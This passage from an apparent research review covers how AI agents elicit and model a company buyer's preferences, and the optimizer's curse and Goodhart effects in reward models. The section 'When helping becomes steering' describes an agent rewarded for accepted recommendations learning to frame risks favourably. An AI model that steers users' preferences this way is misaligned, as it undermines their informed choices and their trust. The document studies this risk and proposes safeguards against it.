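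Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors, including an aggressive young investor and a conservative retiree. Each had a hidden linear utility function. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, played the investors and answered questions without revealing the weights. After each of 15 turns, every method recommended one of 75 portfolios. The table shows the average *regret* (the utility of the best portfolio minus that of the recommended one) over 50 runs. OPEN and PEBOL are two methods from 2024 that also combine a language model with Bayesian updating.

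| Turn | OPEN | PEBOL | GUIDE | GUIDE with portfolio comparisons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.278 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.519 | 0.400 | 0.056 | 0.025 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.081 | 0.027 |

GUIDE was far ahead by turn five, but its regret then more than doubled, mainly for the young investor and the retiree. Tiwari and colleagues think some late questions looked informative but disturbed estimates that were already good. The version that asked only for comparisons between portfolios kept most of its gains. In normal use GUIDE stops once its ranking settles, which should limit the damage, but the test ran for all 15 turns.

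The comparison with OPEN and PEBOL probably overstates GUIDE's advantage, since both ran on a smaller language model, GPT-5.4 mini. GUIDE's advantage over language models that simply interviewed the investor was less consistent, and it reached its lowest regret sooner than they did for only two of the five investors. The survey priors may also have contributed little. In a version without the discovery phase, first-turn regret was 0.442 without the priors and 0.444 with them. Adding the discovery phase then cut it to 0.279.

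The larger problem is that the simulated investors suited the method, because their preferences were linear and some set of weights in GUIDE's model could describe them correctly. A real investor might care about fees only when returns are poor, or might not have settled preferences. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

### Letting a language model do the interview

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested interviews on 388 people. Their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), is simpler and uses no explicit probabilities over weights. Some participants spent up to five minutes answering questions from GPT-4, while others wrote a prompt describing their preferences or labelled examples. GPT-4 then used each person's answers, prompt or labels to predict their judgments on new cases.

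In three separate tasks, GPT-4 had to predict which news articles a person would like, when they thought stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable, and which email addresses they considered valid. Interviews with open-ended questions led to better predictions than prompts the participants wrote for the articles and email addresses, and did about as well for the moral question. Participants generally found being interviewed no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less.

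An interview can bring out things that people forget to mention. In an example from Li and colleagues, a reader says they like science and dislike finance, and mentions reading a lot about tennis only when asked about hobbies. Asking our buyer what could go wrong might similarly have revealed how they felt about companies with a single customer. The evidence is limited, however, because each method had only 20 to 30 participants per task, and the email task measured people's beliefs about a technical format more than their preferences. Choosing an article is also a much smaller decision than buying a company.

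Users can also learn what to say by reacting to a proposal. In *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin had language models play principals, parents and officials who wanted new start times for ten San Francisco schools. Each simulated person had a hidden utility function but described their concerns in ordinary language. An agent that could propose schedules and revise them in conversation found the best one 65% of the time. With a single exchange, it found the best one 17% of the time, even though the simulated person tried to share everything relevant at the start.

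After an interview, the agent still has to turn the user's answers into numerical weights. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) compared three ways of doing this for people looking for a home. In the first, the language model that ran the interview set the weights itself. In the second, the model only ranked the features by importance, and a program drew random weights that tended to be larger for higher-ranked features. The third used the same hand-written weights for everyone, regardless of the interview. Each set of weights was then the starting point for 25 comparisons between homes in Madrid, with a language model playing the user.

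Eichelbeck and colleagues measured how often the final estimates put two homes in the right order, where random guessing would score 0.5. Starting from the model's own weights led to an accuracy of 0.488, so 25 answers were not enough to correct them. Starting from its ranking led to 0.613 and from the hand-written weights to 0.605, a difference well within the margin of error. Asking a language model to rank features therefore seems safer than asking it for exact weights, but in this test the interview barely improved on sensible hand-written defaults. Those defaults may have done well because they already assumed that users wanted low prices, as all four simulated users did. The best result is only moderately better than guessing, which suggests that 25 comparisons are too few for a choice with a dozen features, at least when the user is played by a language model that answers somewhat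 inconsistently.

### When a question is worth asking

Each question takes some of the user's time, and a good guess can make it unnecessary. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model this trade-off. A user has n yes-or-no preferences. The agent asks about k of them, guesses the others and gets B wrong. The user's utility is

U = n − k − B,

so each question costs as much as one wrong guess. At that price, finding out a single preference is never worth a question for its own sake. A question is worthwhile only if the answer helps the agent guess other preferences.

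In the model, users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and each user differs from their group on each preference with probability p. The table applies the formula to ten preferences, assuming the agent always makes the best available guess.

| Users | No questions | One question | Two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups, p = 0.1 | 5.00 | 7.38 | 6.56 |
| Equal groups, p = 0.4 | 5.00 | 4.68 | 4.16 |
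| 90% in one group, p = 0.1 | 8.20 | 7.38 | 7.02 |

When the groups are equal in size and few users depart from their group's preferences, one answer reveals a lot about a user's other preferences, and a second question isn't worth asking. When users often depart from their group, one answer reveals little, so the agent should guess. It should also guess when 90% of users belong to one group, but the average score of 8.20 then combines an average of 9 for the majority with an average of 1 for the minority. An agent that asks only when a question helps the average user will therefore keep failing people with unusual tastes.

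Park and colleagues also tried the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with a penalty for each question equal to 0.3 of the penalty for a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility, while asking one or two was no better than asking none. The best number rose to nine, and then to all ten, as they gave more weight to the users who did worst.

For somebody buying a company, a wrong guess can cost years of income and a question takes a minute, so the agent should ask far more questions than the model's original price suggests, but it still needs a rule for when to stop. *VISTA* (2026), a system that predicts people's survey answers, stops when the best remaining question would be much less informative than the first one was. This rule adapts to the user but doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. The buyer's agent would do better to check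 whether any likely answer could still change the recommendation, and by how much. *Robo-advising* (2019) models the same trade-off for an automated adviser that can either invest on its current estimate of a client's risk preference or ask the client to choose a portfolio. Asking improves the estimate, but the client has to spend time on research.

### Risk-tolerance questionnaires

Human financial advisers have long faced this problem. Regulators in many countries require them to assess a client's willingness to take risks, but don't prescribe a method. Advisers usually use a short questionnaire. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) uses one from the broker Charles Schwab, which has two questions about time horizon and five about risk tolerance. One asks whether the client is willing to take more or less risk than average, and another asks what kinds of investment they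 have owned. *Measuring Financial Advice* (2021) describes a typical next step, in which a weighted sum of the answers gives a risk score, which the adviser converts into percentages of the portfolio at different levels of risk. This score is also additive, but the client has not chosen the weights.

A single score can also mix up different things. Grable (2017), in *Financial Risk Tolerance*, distinguishes tolerance, a person's willingness to take risks, from capacity, their financial ability to withstand a loss. A retiree with small savings might have high tolerance but little capacity. Grable adds that practitioners and firms designed nearly all of these tests, and that few of the tests follow recognised principles of test design.

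*A Comparison of Financial Risk-Tolerance Assessment Methods in Predicting Subsequent Risk Tolerance* (2024) compares three methods, using surveys of 365 people in October 2020 and again about six months later. The first method was a scale of 13 multiple-choice questions. The second was a single question from the US Survey of Consumer Finances, which asks how much financial risk a person will take, with answers from none to "substantial". The third offered a gamble on a new job with an even chance of doubling the family's income or cutting it by a third. People who accepted then considered a possible cut of a half, and people who refused considered a cut of 20%. Someone with logarithmic utility would accept the original gamble and be indifferent between accepting and refusing the one with a cut of a half.

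The table shows how much of the variation in later answers and later shareholdings a statistical model could explain using each method.

| Method | Same test six months later | Later share of savings in stocks and other risky assets |
|---|---|---|
| 13-question scale | 61% | Over 25% |
| Single question | 47% | Over 25% |
| Job gambles | 15% | About 20% |

All of these models also included income, wealth, education and other characteristics, so the questionnaires explain only part of how well the models did. The gambles are closest to the economic theory of risk but did worst, perhaps because people find questions about probabilities hard and guess. The single question did surprisingly well for how little effort it takes.

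These results are respectable by Grable's standards. He counts a test as useful if its correlation with behaviour is above 0.35, the level at which it explains about 12% of the variation. But the same person can get different results from different tests. *Robo-advising* cites a 2003 experiment by Yook and Everett in which six standard questionnaires gave poorly correlated results for the same investors.

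Investors' holdings are an imperfect measure of what they want. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) studied more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and their 800,000 clients. The least risk-tolerant clients had about 40% of their portfolios in risky assets, compared with 80% for the most tolerant, so stated preferences did matter. But risk tolerance, age, income and all other recorded client characteristics together explained only 13% of the variation in this share. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 32%, and where the researchers could see an adviser's own portfolio, it was the strongest predictor of the clients' portfolios.

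Defaults may have a similar effect. *Why Do Desired Stock Allocations Differ from Actual Holdings?*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reports that older Americans saving for retirement seem to hold more in stocks than they would like, possibly because many workplace plans put them in a standard fund unless they choose otherwise. A weak match between questionnaire answers and a portfolio could therefore mean that the questionnaire is poor, or that somebody else chose the portfolio. An AI agent that picks a client's investments and later treats those holdings as evidence of the client's preferences would partly be learning from its own choices.

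## What if the user does not yet know what they want?

Questionnaires and interviews assume that the buyer already has preferences. Many psychologists doubt this for large, unfamiliar decisions. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) reviews two decades of experiments and concludes that people often form a preference while answering the question, so the way someone asks affects what they prefer. He applies this to choices such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, and it surely applies to buying a first company too. An agent could then record the buyer's answers perfectly and still have little idea which company would suit them, because different questions would have produced different answers.

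### Bets that people choose but price lower

The best-known evidence comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with similar average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

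Anyone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. They reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so they weren't simply indifferent. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point and focus more on the odds.

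The students had no money at stake, so Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino with 44 people who played with their own money (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). When the bets were favourable, players chose the safer bet 229 times out of 484. In 185 of those 229 cases (81%), they then put a higher price on the riskier one. Players who chose the riskier bet put a higher price on the safer one in only 25 of 255 cases.

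Inconsistency of this kind can cost money. Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded the answers of one student who preferred a near-certain 400 points to an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600, but ended up pricing the first bet at 400 and the second at 550. A trader could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one, which he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer without having played either bet. The researchers interviewed 11 students who had reversed their preferences when playing for real stakes. Six changed their answers after a little persuasion, three changed theirs only after hearing how a trader could exploit them, and two insisted that both answers were right.

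Slovic describes how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible flaws in the psychologists' work on preference reversals and designed experiments to discredit it, but still found reversals. Later researchers did eliminate them in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and lost heavily when they were inconsistent. People can therefore learn to be consistent with enough practice, which someone buying their first company won't have.

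An agent that asks which of two companies the buyer would rather own may therefore get a different ranking from one that asks what each is worth to them. If Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation applies here, the buyer will give extra weight to earnings when asked about price, because earnings are already in dollars. Language models were similarly inconsistent when they answered for the user, so replacing the buyer with a model doesn't avoid the problem.

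Forming a preference on the spot can be rational. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, point out that the context of a choice can contain useful information. For example, a buyer may learn from the listings that most laundries for sale depend on one large customer. But such a preference may not last. Experiments by Simon (2008) suggest that people construct preferences to serve the decision in front of them, without binding themselves in later ones. So if a buyer states a preference while comparing two laundries, an agent should be careful about applying it when it later shows them a printing company.

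### Qualities a buyer can inspect, experience or only trust

If the buyer's preferences take shape during the conversation, the agent can help shape them well. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, studied how well current agents do this. They start from economists' distinction between three kinds of product quality. A buyer can inspect *search* qualities, such as price, before buying. *Experience* qualities, such as the comfort of a boot, become clear in use. A buyer without expert knowledge has to take *credence* qualities on trust.

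CoPref, their model of a user, applies the same categories to preferences. A direct question is enough to find out what price someone wants to pay. They may need to see examples before they know which style they like. If they have never heard of lug depth, which determines where a hiking boot is safe to use, they need an explanation before they can have any preference about it. For somebody buying a business, the categories might look like this:

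| Kind of quality | Examples in a company | What could help the buyer form a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Can inspect | Price, distance from home | A direct question |
| Must experience | Calls from the manager at night, having to dismiss an employee | Detailed examples, or a week with an owner |
| Must take on trust | Dependence on one customer, a lease the landlord may refuse to transfer | An explanation of what could go wrong |

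If the agent had asked our buyer how much "customer concentration" they would accept, the buyer would probably have guessed. The agent could instead explain that one hospital supplies most of the laundry's revenue, and show what would happen to the loan payments if the hospital left. Qualities that the buyer can judge only by experience are harder to explain, because a listing conveys very little of what it is like to own a company. An explanation also can't settle whether the manager will stay.

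Saracay and colleagues first tested the categories on 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. All asked for help at least once. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The same feature often fell into different categories for different people, so an agent can't handle a feature the same way for every user. But the researchers counted any written preference as a success, so these figures don't show that people would stand by what they wrote.

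CoShop, the researchers' test for agents, uses simulated shoppers based on real people's purchases and ratings of clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target item but starts out aware of only a few of their preferences. The agent talks to the shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences they have formed by that point. The table shows how often shoppers picked the target.

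| Model | Fashion | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 26% | 23% | 8% |

No model scored above 56%, although finding the items was not the main difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when the researchers gave it all the shopper's preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to learn them through conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when a question could reveal any preference, and 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations.

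The shoppers learned too little from the conversations about what they wanted. On average, they knew no more than 54% of their preferences by the end, and they sometimes failed to recognise the target when it was on the list. The researchers had told every agent about the three categories, yet none explained a technical feature unprompted. GPT-5.2 often stopped talking early to search more, and it used a fifth of its questions to confirm something shoppers had already said. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of example items with complete ones, its average accuracy rose from 36% to 46%.

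Some of the low scores may come from the design of the test. A statistical rule used each person's past purchases to sort features into the three categories, and it treated a book's author as something the agent had to explain to every reader. More importantly, each shopper's target is fixed in advance, and every preference they form agrees with it. The conversation can therefore reveal preferences but can't create them or lead the shopper astray, so CoShop doesn't test the most troubling part of Slovic's claim. Another shopping test, *AcCoRD* (2026), allows some change, since some of its simulated users want something unavailable and will settle for an alternative.

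### Stated, revealed and informed preferences

So far, the true value of a company has meant its value in the buyer's informed judgment. Informed judgment is one of three common answers to which preferences should count, along with what the buyer says they want and what they actually choose.

An agent that relies on stated wishes treats the buyer as the authority on their own life. The buyer can correct the agent's summary of what they said and usually has time to think before answering. But the betting experiments show that two reasonable questions can lead to opposite answers, and the buyer's original request didn't mention customers.

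Actual choices are useful evidence because people give something up to make them. A buyer who asks for a quiet life but keeps making offers on restaurants has revealed something that an interview might miss. Choices are also plentiful, and people don't have to put their reasons into words. But the same choice can come from very different states of mind. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue in *The Inversion Problem* (2023) that algorithms often predict behaviour when their designers want to know the mental state behind it.

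In their example, a "smart" pantry learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they limit themselves to a few small bags. The pantry gradually replaces these with large ones, and the owner eats far more than they want to. The pantry's predictions are accurate, and more data would only make them more accurate. To serve the owner better, it would need some theory of how self-control affects eating.

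The example is fictional, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan also describe an audit of Facebook. Its feed ranked posts lower if they came from friends of another race, for users in the United States, or another religion, for users in India. When researchers asked users what they wanted to see, users valued posts from friends inside and outside their own group equally. The feed's algorithm seems to have learned from quick, automatic clicks, since Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, did not show the same pattern.

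*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a related model in which a platform can keep increasing the time people spend on it until they suddenly quit. False beliefs also make preferences harder to infer. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) tries to infer people's beliefs and biases along with their preferences, and finds that a few observed actions often fit several explanations. Our buyer may keep opening restaurant listings because they want a restaurant, because they wrongly think that restaurants run themselves or because they enjoy the photographs.

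Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest giving more weight to deliberate actions, and surveying a small group of users to learn how behaviour relates to what people want. Both methods would help, but they rely on a standard beyond behaviour. The researchers treat a preference as what someone would choose with more deliberation, and they accept that nobody can measure it.

The third answer, informed preference, best explains why the laundry is a bad recommendation, even though it fits what the buyer said and they might well have bought it. An agent that aims at informed preferences can correct a factual mistake without imposing its own tastes.

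Nobody can observe these preferences directly, however, and there may not be a single set to find. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider them a partial solution. They work when someone changes their mind because they have learned a fact or thought harder, but people's values can also change. Suppose the buyer comes to love being in charge after two years and stops caring about free time. The new preference isn't a better-informed version of the old one, so the agent can't use information alone to decide which to serve. Informed preference is therefore a good standard for a hidden contract, where almost any buyer would react the same way, but it is much less help in deciding how many hours of work are worth an extra $50,000.

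### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would not make any of these preferences the final target for a general-purpose assistant. In their view, preferences come from people's values and reasons. A ranking shows that someone prefers A to B but not why, so it is a poor guide to what they would think of a new option. Their values may also not produce a ranking at all. In one example, a person must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. A utility function cannot represent this because it gives every option a number. Some preferences also involve harm to other people.

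The researchers propose that an assistant should instead follow standards for good assistants that society would have to agree on. It would admit when it was unsure what the user wanted, help them think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and refuse to harm others. The researchers accept that an ordinary score is adequate for narrower tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip.

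The assistant still needs an objective. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it must learn each user's preferences, and an agent with ten thousand listings has to rank them. Their proposal would matter more at the end of the search. Choosing between company A, with its short hours, and company B, with its higher earnings, partly means choosing a way of life. A good assistant would explain what each involves, even if one scored slightly higher.

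### When helping becomes steering

An agent that helps a buyer decide what they want also influences the standard the buyer will judge it by. Stuart Armstrong's *What does an imperfect agent want?* (2016) compares two ways of defining a preference for an AI. If its designers assume that a true preference already exists, the AI's task is to discover it, so at first it has no reason to manipulate anyone. But people don't have access to such a preference. If the designers define the preference by the person's answers, they have real data, but the AI can do better by changing the answers.

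Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the same incentive in a simple formula. Let cₜ be the user's instruction at time t, sₜ the situation and R(sₜ, cₜ) the agent's reward for meeting that instruction. An agent that maximises the total over time,

U = Σ R(sₜ, cₜ),

benefits when the user gives instructions that are easy to satisfy, so it has a reason to encourage them.

Suppose the buyer's agent earns a point whenever the buyer accepts a recommendation, and 150 of the 200 companies it has found each depend on a single customer. If the agent explains the danger, the buyer may reject all 150. If it calls the same arrangement "a secure long-term contract", the buyer may accept any of the 200. Both descriptions could be accurate. Training that rewards accepted recommendations will favour whichever wording gets more of them, even if the agent has no plan to deceive anyone.

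One possible solution is an agent that has no preference between different sets of instructions. It would work hard on whatever the user asked but have no reason to change the request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is still unclear how to build one at scale. It is also hard to define which influence is acceptable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences can change. Each one either risks influence that people wouldn't want or makes the AI too cautious. For example, an agent that avoided all influence couldn't warn the buyer about the hospital contract.

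Dutta, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Problem Solving Through Human–AI Preference-based Cooperation*, accept this risk and still argue that people and agents should build the objective together. They focus mainly on expert work such as programming, where requirements often change as people come to understand the problem. In their framework, the utility function Uₜ changes over time as the person compares drafts, edits them and explains what is wrong. They argue that having the agent work alone is worse, because a person who sees only the finished solution has no chance to correct the agent's early assumptions.

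They also propose safeguards. The user's preferences should prevail in any conflict with the agent's, and the agent should clearly announce any change to the objective. A second agent, which the first cannot manipulate, would alert the user to any change the first failed to announce. These safeguards would catch an agent that quietly raised the buyer's price limit. They would help less with the "secure long-term contract", because the buyer had no earlier preference to protect and the written objective hasn't changed.

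Doctors face a similar difficulty when patients choose a treatment. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argued that doctors help construct patients' preferences when they inform them, and should do so consciously but without dominating them. MacLean offered no simple rules for this, but the betting experiments suggest a partial check for an agent. It can describe the contract both as steady income and as dependence on one customer, and treat the buyer's preference as unsettled if their answer changes.

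## Why does the best-scoring option tend to disappoint?

The company that the agent ranks first will tend to be worse than its score suggests, even if the buyer knows exactly what they want, the formula expresses it correctly, and no seller is trying to fool the agent. The agent calculates the scores from incomplete data, so some companies score too high and others too low, and those that score too high are more likely to come first.

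Smith and Winkler (2006) named the problem in *The optimizer's curse*. They were writing about decision analysts, who estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They suggested that the resulting disappointment may be one reason managers grow sceptical of such analyses.

### The optimiser's curse

Let Uᵢ be the true value of company i and Vᵢ its score, so that Vᵢ = Uᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the error. Suppose every score is unbiased, which means that each company's error averages zero. Let V* and U* be the score and the true value of whichever company scores highest. Then, for any set of true values,

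E[V*] = E[max Vᵢ] ≥ max E[Vᵢ] = max Uᵢ ≥ E[U*].

The first inequality holds because the highest score is always at least as high as the score of the truly best company. The second holds because the top-scoring company cannot be better than the best one. So although each score is unbiased before the agent selects the highest, the winner's score is on average at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if errors ever put the wrong company first.

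If three companies are equally good and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score is 0.85 too high on average. The problem shrinks as the companies become easier to tell apart. When their true values are 1 apart, the agent picks the best company 73% of the time and the average overstatement is 0.54. When they are 3 apart, it picks the best one 98% of the time and the overstatement is 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007). A simulation error in the original paper had made the problem look much smaller, with an overstatement of 0.22 when the values are 1 apart.

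An agent with thousands of listings doesn't know how far apart the true values are, so it is useful to treat them as random too. Suppose true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores then vary as much because of error as because of true value, so on average half of any score is real:

E[U | V] = V/2.

The table shows what happens as the agent compares more companies.

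| Companies compared | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Best true value available | Regret (best minus winner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 1.13 |

The buyer does best with the widest search, which raises the winner's true value from 1.09 to 2.72, but the gap between score and true value grows by the same amount. A buyer who judged agents by how closely a company's true value matched its score would prefer the agent that looked at ten companies, and would end up with a worse one.

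The overstatement also matters when the buyer already knows the value of one option, such as keeping their job and buying nothing. Suppose not buying is worth 1 on the same scale. A company then needs a score above 2 to be the better choice, and an agent that recommends anything scoring above 1 will often give bad advice. If the agent has compared only ten companies, even the one with the highest score is barely better on average than not buying.

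### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each score before comparing it with anything. Suppose true values have an average of m and a standard deviation of s, and a company's error has a standard deviation of σ. If both are normal, the best estimate of its true value is

E[U | V] = m + (V − m) × s² / (s² + σ²).

Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage* because it moves each score towards the average. Noisier scores move further. If m, s and σ are right, the winner's adjusted score is correct on average, however many companies the agent compared.

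When all the scores are equally noisy, shrinkage changes what the buyer should expect but not which company comes first. It can change the ranking when some companies have better data than others. Suppose true values are standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the half of companies with thorough accounts and 2 for the half with poor records. About 96% of the companies that score above 3 then have poor records, because a score that high usually requires a large error.

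A company that scores 3 has an expected true value of 2.4 if its accounts are thorough and 0.6 if its records are poor. A well-documented company that scores only 1 has an expected true value of 0.8, so it is a better choice than a poorly documented one that scores 3. Ranking by raw score favours companies with poor records, even if no seller has hidden anything. In a search of 10,000 companies, the highest raw score nearly always belongs to a company with poor records, and its expected true value is about 1.6. Picking the highest adjusted score instead raises the expected true value to about 3.3.

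A drawback of shrinkage is that an excellent company with poor records will rarely reach the shortlist. The agent also has to estimate m, s and σ, for example from past sales of similar companies. *Inference on Winners* derives estimates and confidence intervals that correct for selecting the best result. One of its examples is the investment strategy with the best past performance, for which finance has its own correction, the deflated Sharpe ratio.

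Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the problem in AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of test questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers also tested the resulting instructions on 600 questions not used in the selection. With 16 test questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on the 600. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

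In one check with 16 questions, the winners' measured advantage over the other versions in their round was too high by 5.0 points on average, and shrinkage reduced this error to 0.6. However, stricter rules for accepting a new version, including one based on shrinkage, did not lead to better instructions by the end of a run. Shrinkage was unlikely to change which version came first, because all four were tested on the same questions and their scores were therefore about equally noisy.

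### How accurate a score needs to be

In the examples with equally noisy scores, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71. With normal distributions, this is also the share of the possible gain that the agent gets, so an agent choosing from ten options gains 1.09 out of a possible 1.54. But the share depends on the correlation among the options the agent is choosing between, which can be much lower than the correlation in general.

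Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts where the answers tended to be all good or all bad. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest captured only 21% of the gain that a perfect choice would have achieved over a random one.

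Ties were part of the problem, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and the top answer almost always tied with another. On a separate set of paired answers, asking the judge which of the two was better raised the share of the gain from 21% to 61%, although Landesberg did not find an improvement in every test with four answers. An LLM judge for our buyer could have the same weakness. It might reliably score laundries above nightclubs but be little better than chance at picking the best laundry.

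### When a few errors are enormous

So far, a wider search has always found better companies. This depends on very large errors being extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution.

Suppose instead that 999 listings in 1,000 have exactly the right score. The remaining one has a data-entry fault, such as a misplaced decimal point, which adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 100. True values are still standard normal. The winner's expected true value is about 1.5 if the agent compares ten companies and 2.4 if it compares 100, but it falls to 2.0 for 1,000 companies and below 0.1 for 10,000. The largest search almost always includes a company whose score is inflated by a fault, and the company that wins this way is on average hardly better than one picked at random.

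Shrinking every score by the same fraction would not help, because the faulty listing would still come first. An agent that knew how common these faults were could do better, because it could work out that a score of 4 has a 97% chance of being genuine and a score of 5 has a 73% chance of being a fault. It should therefore prefer a company that scores 4 to one that scores 50.

The mathematical version of this problem involves *heavy-tailed* errors, for which the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. One example is a power law, where doubling the size of a large error divides its probability by a fixed factor. The errors in the faulty listings look heavy-tailed over a realistic range of scores, but they aren't truly so. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out what happens to the true value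 as an agent keeps a smaller and smaller top fraction of the options, assuming that the error is independent of the true value.

| True value | Error | What stricter selection does to the expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps raising it |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Raises it, then makes no difference |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Raises it, then lowers it to the average of all options |
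| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps raising it, and the score becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Raises it at first, but can eventually lower it |

A high overall correlation offers little protection in the third case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is that even with a correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14% could be counterproductive. But the point at which selection becomes harmful varies enormously, and in their example of the last case it was only around the top one in four million.

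Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for an agent that accepts any option scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value of the accepted option back to the average of all options. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the agent does no worse than if it had chosen at random. If the error's tail is light enough and true values have no upper limit, raising the threshold increases the expected true value without limit.

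For an investor, the true values may be heavy-tailed too, as Kwa and colleagues point out about financial returns. A very high score is then more believable, because some investments are that good. An agent that capped all scores to guard against errors could not recognise those investments.

### When the error depends on the true value

The error may also be related to the true value, and then even normal errors can be harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula for this case. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. For a high threshold v,

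E[U | V > v] ≈ v × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They assume that true values vary more than errors, which guarantees that the fraction is positive and that searching harder helps. If errors vary more, the fraction can be negative. Suppose the true value has a standard deviation of 1, the error has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.75. The fraction is then −0.25, so the higher a company scores, the worse it tends to be. This could happen if the objective leaves out a criterion, so that the things that make a company a bad purchase also improve its figures, as the laundry's single contract did.

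Kwa and colleagues show that unbiased scores are not safe either. In their example, the score is exactly right for companies more than one standard deviation from the average, and has an unbiased normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for everything in between. At very high scores, lucky middling companies vastly outnumber truly exceptional ones. However strict the threshold, the expected true value never gets far. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it works out at 1, which doesn't affect their argument.)

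### Measuring the rise and fall

Developers of language models face this problem when they use a *reward model*, which learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They can have a language model write n answers and keep the one with the highest predicted reward, which is called best-of-n. They can also train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as either method optimises more strongly for predicted reward, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

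Human judgments on this scale would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then selected answers by the proxy's score and checked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

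For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

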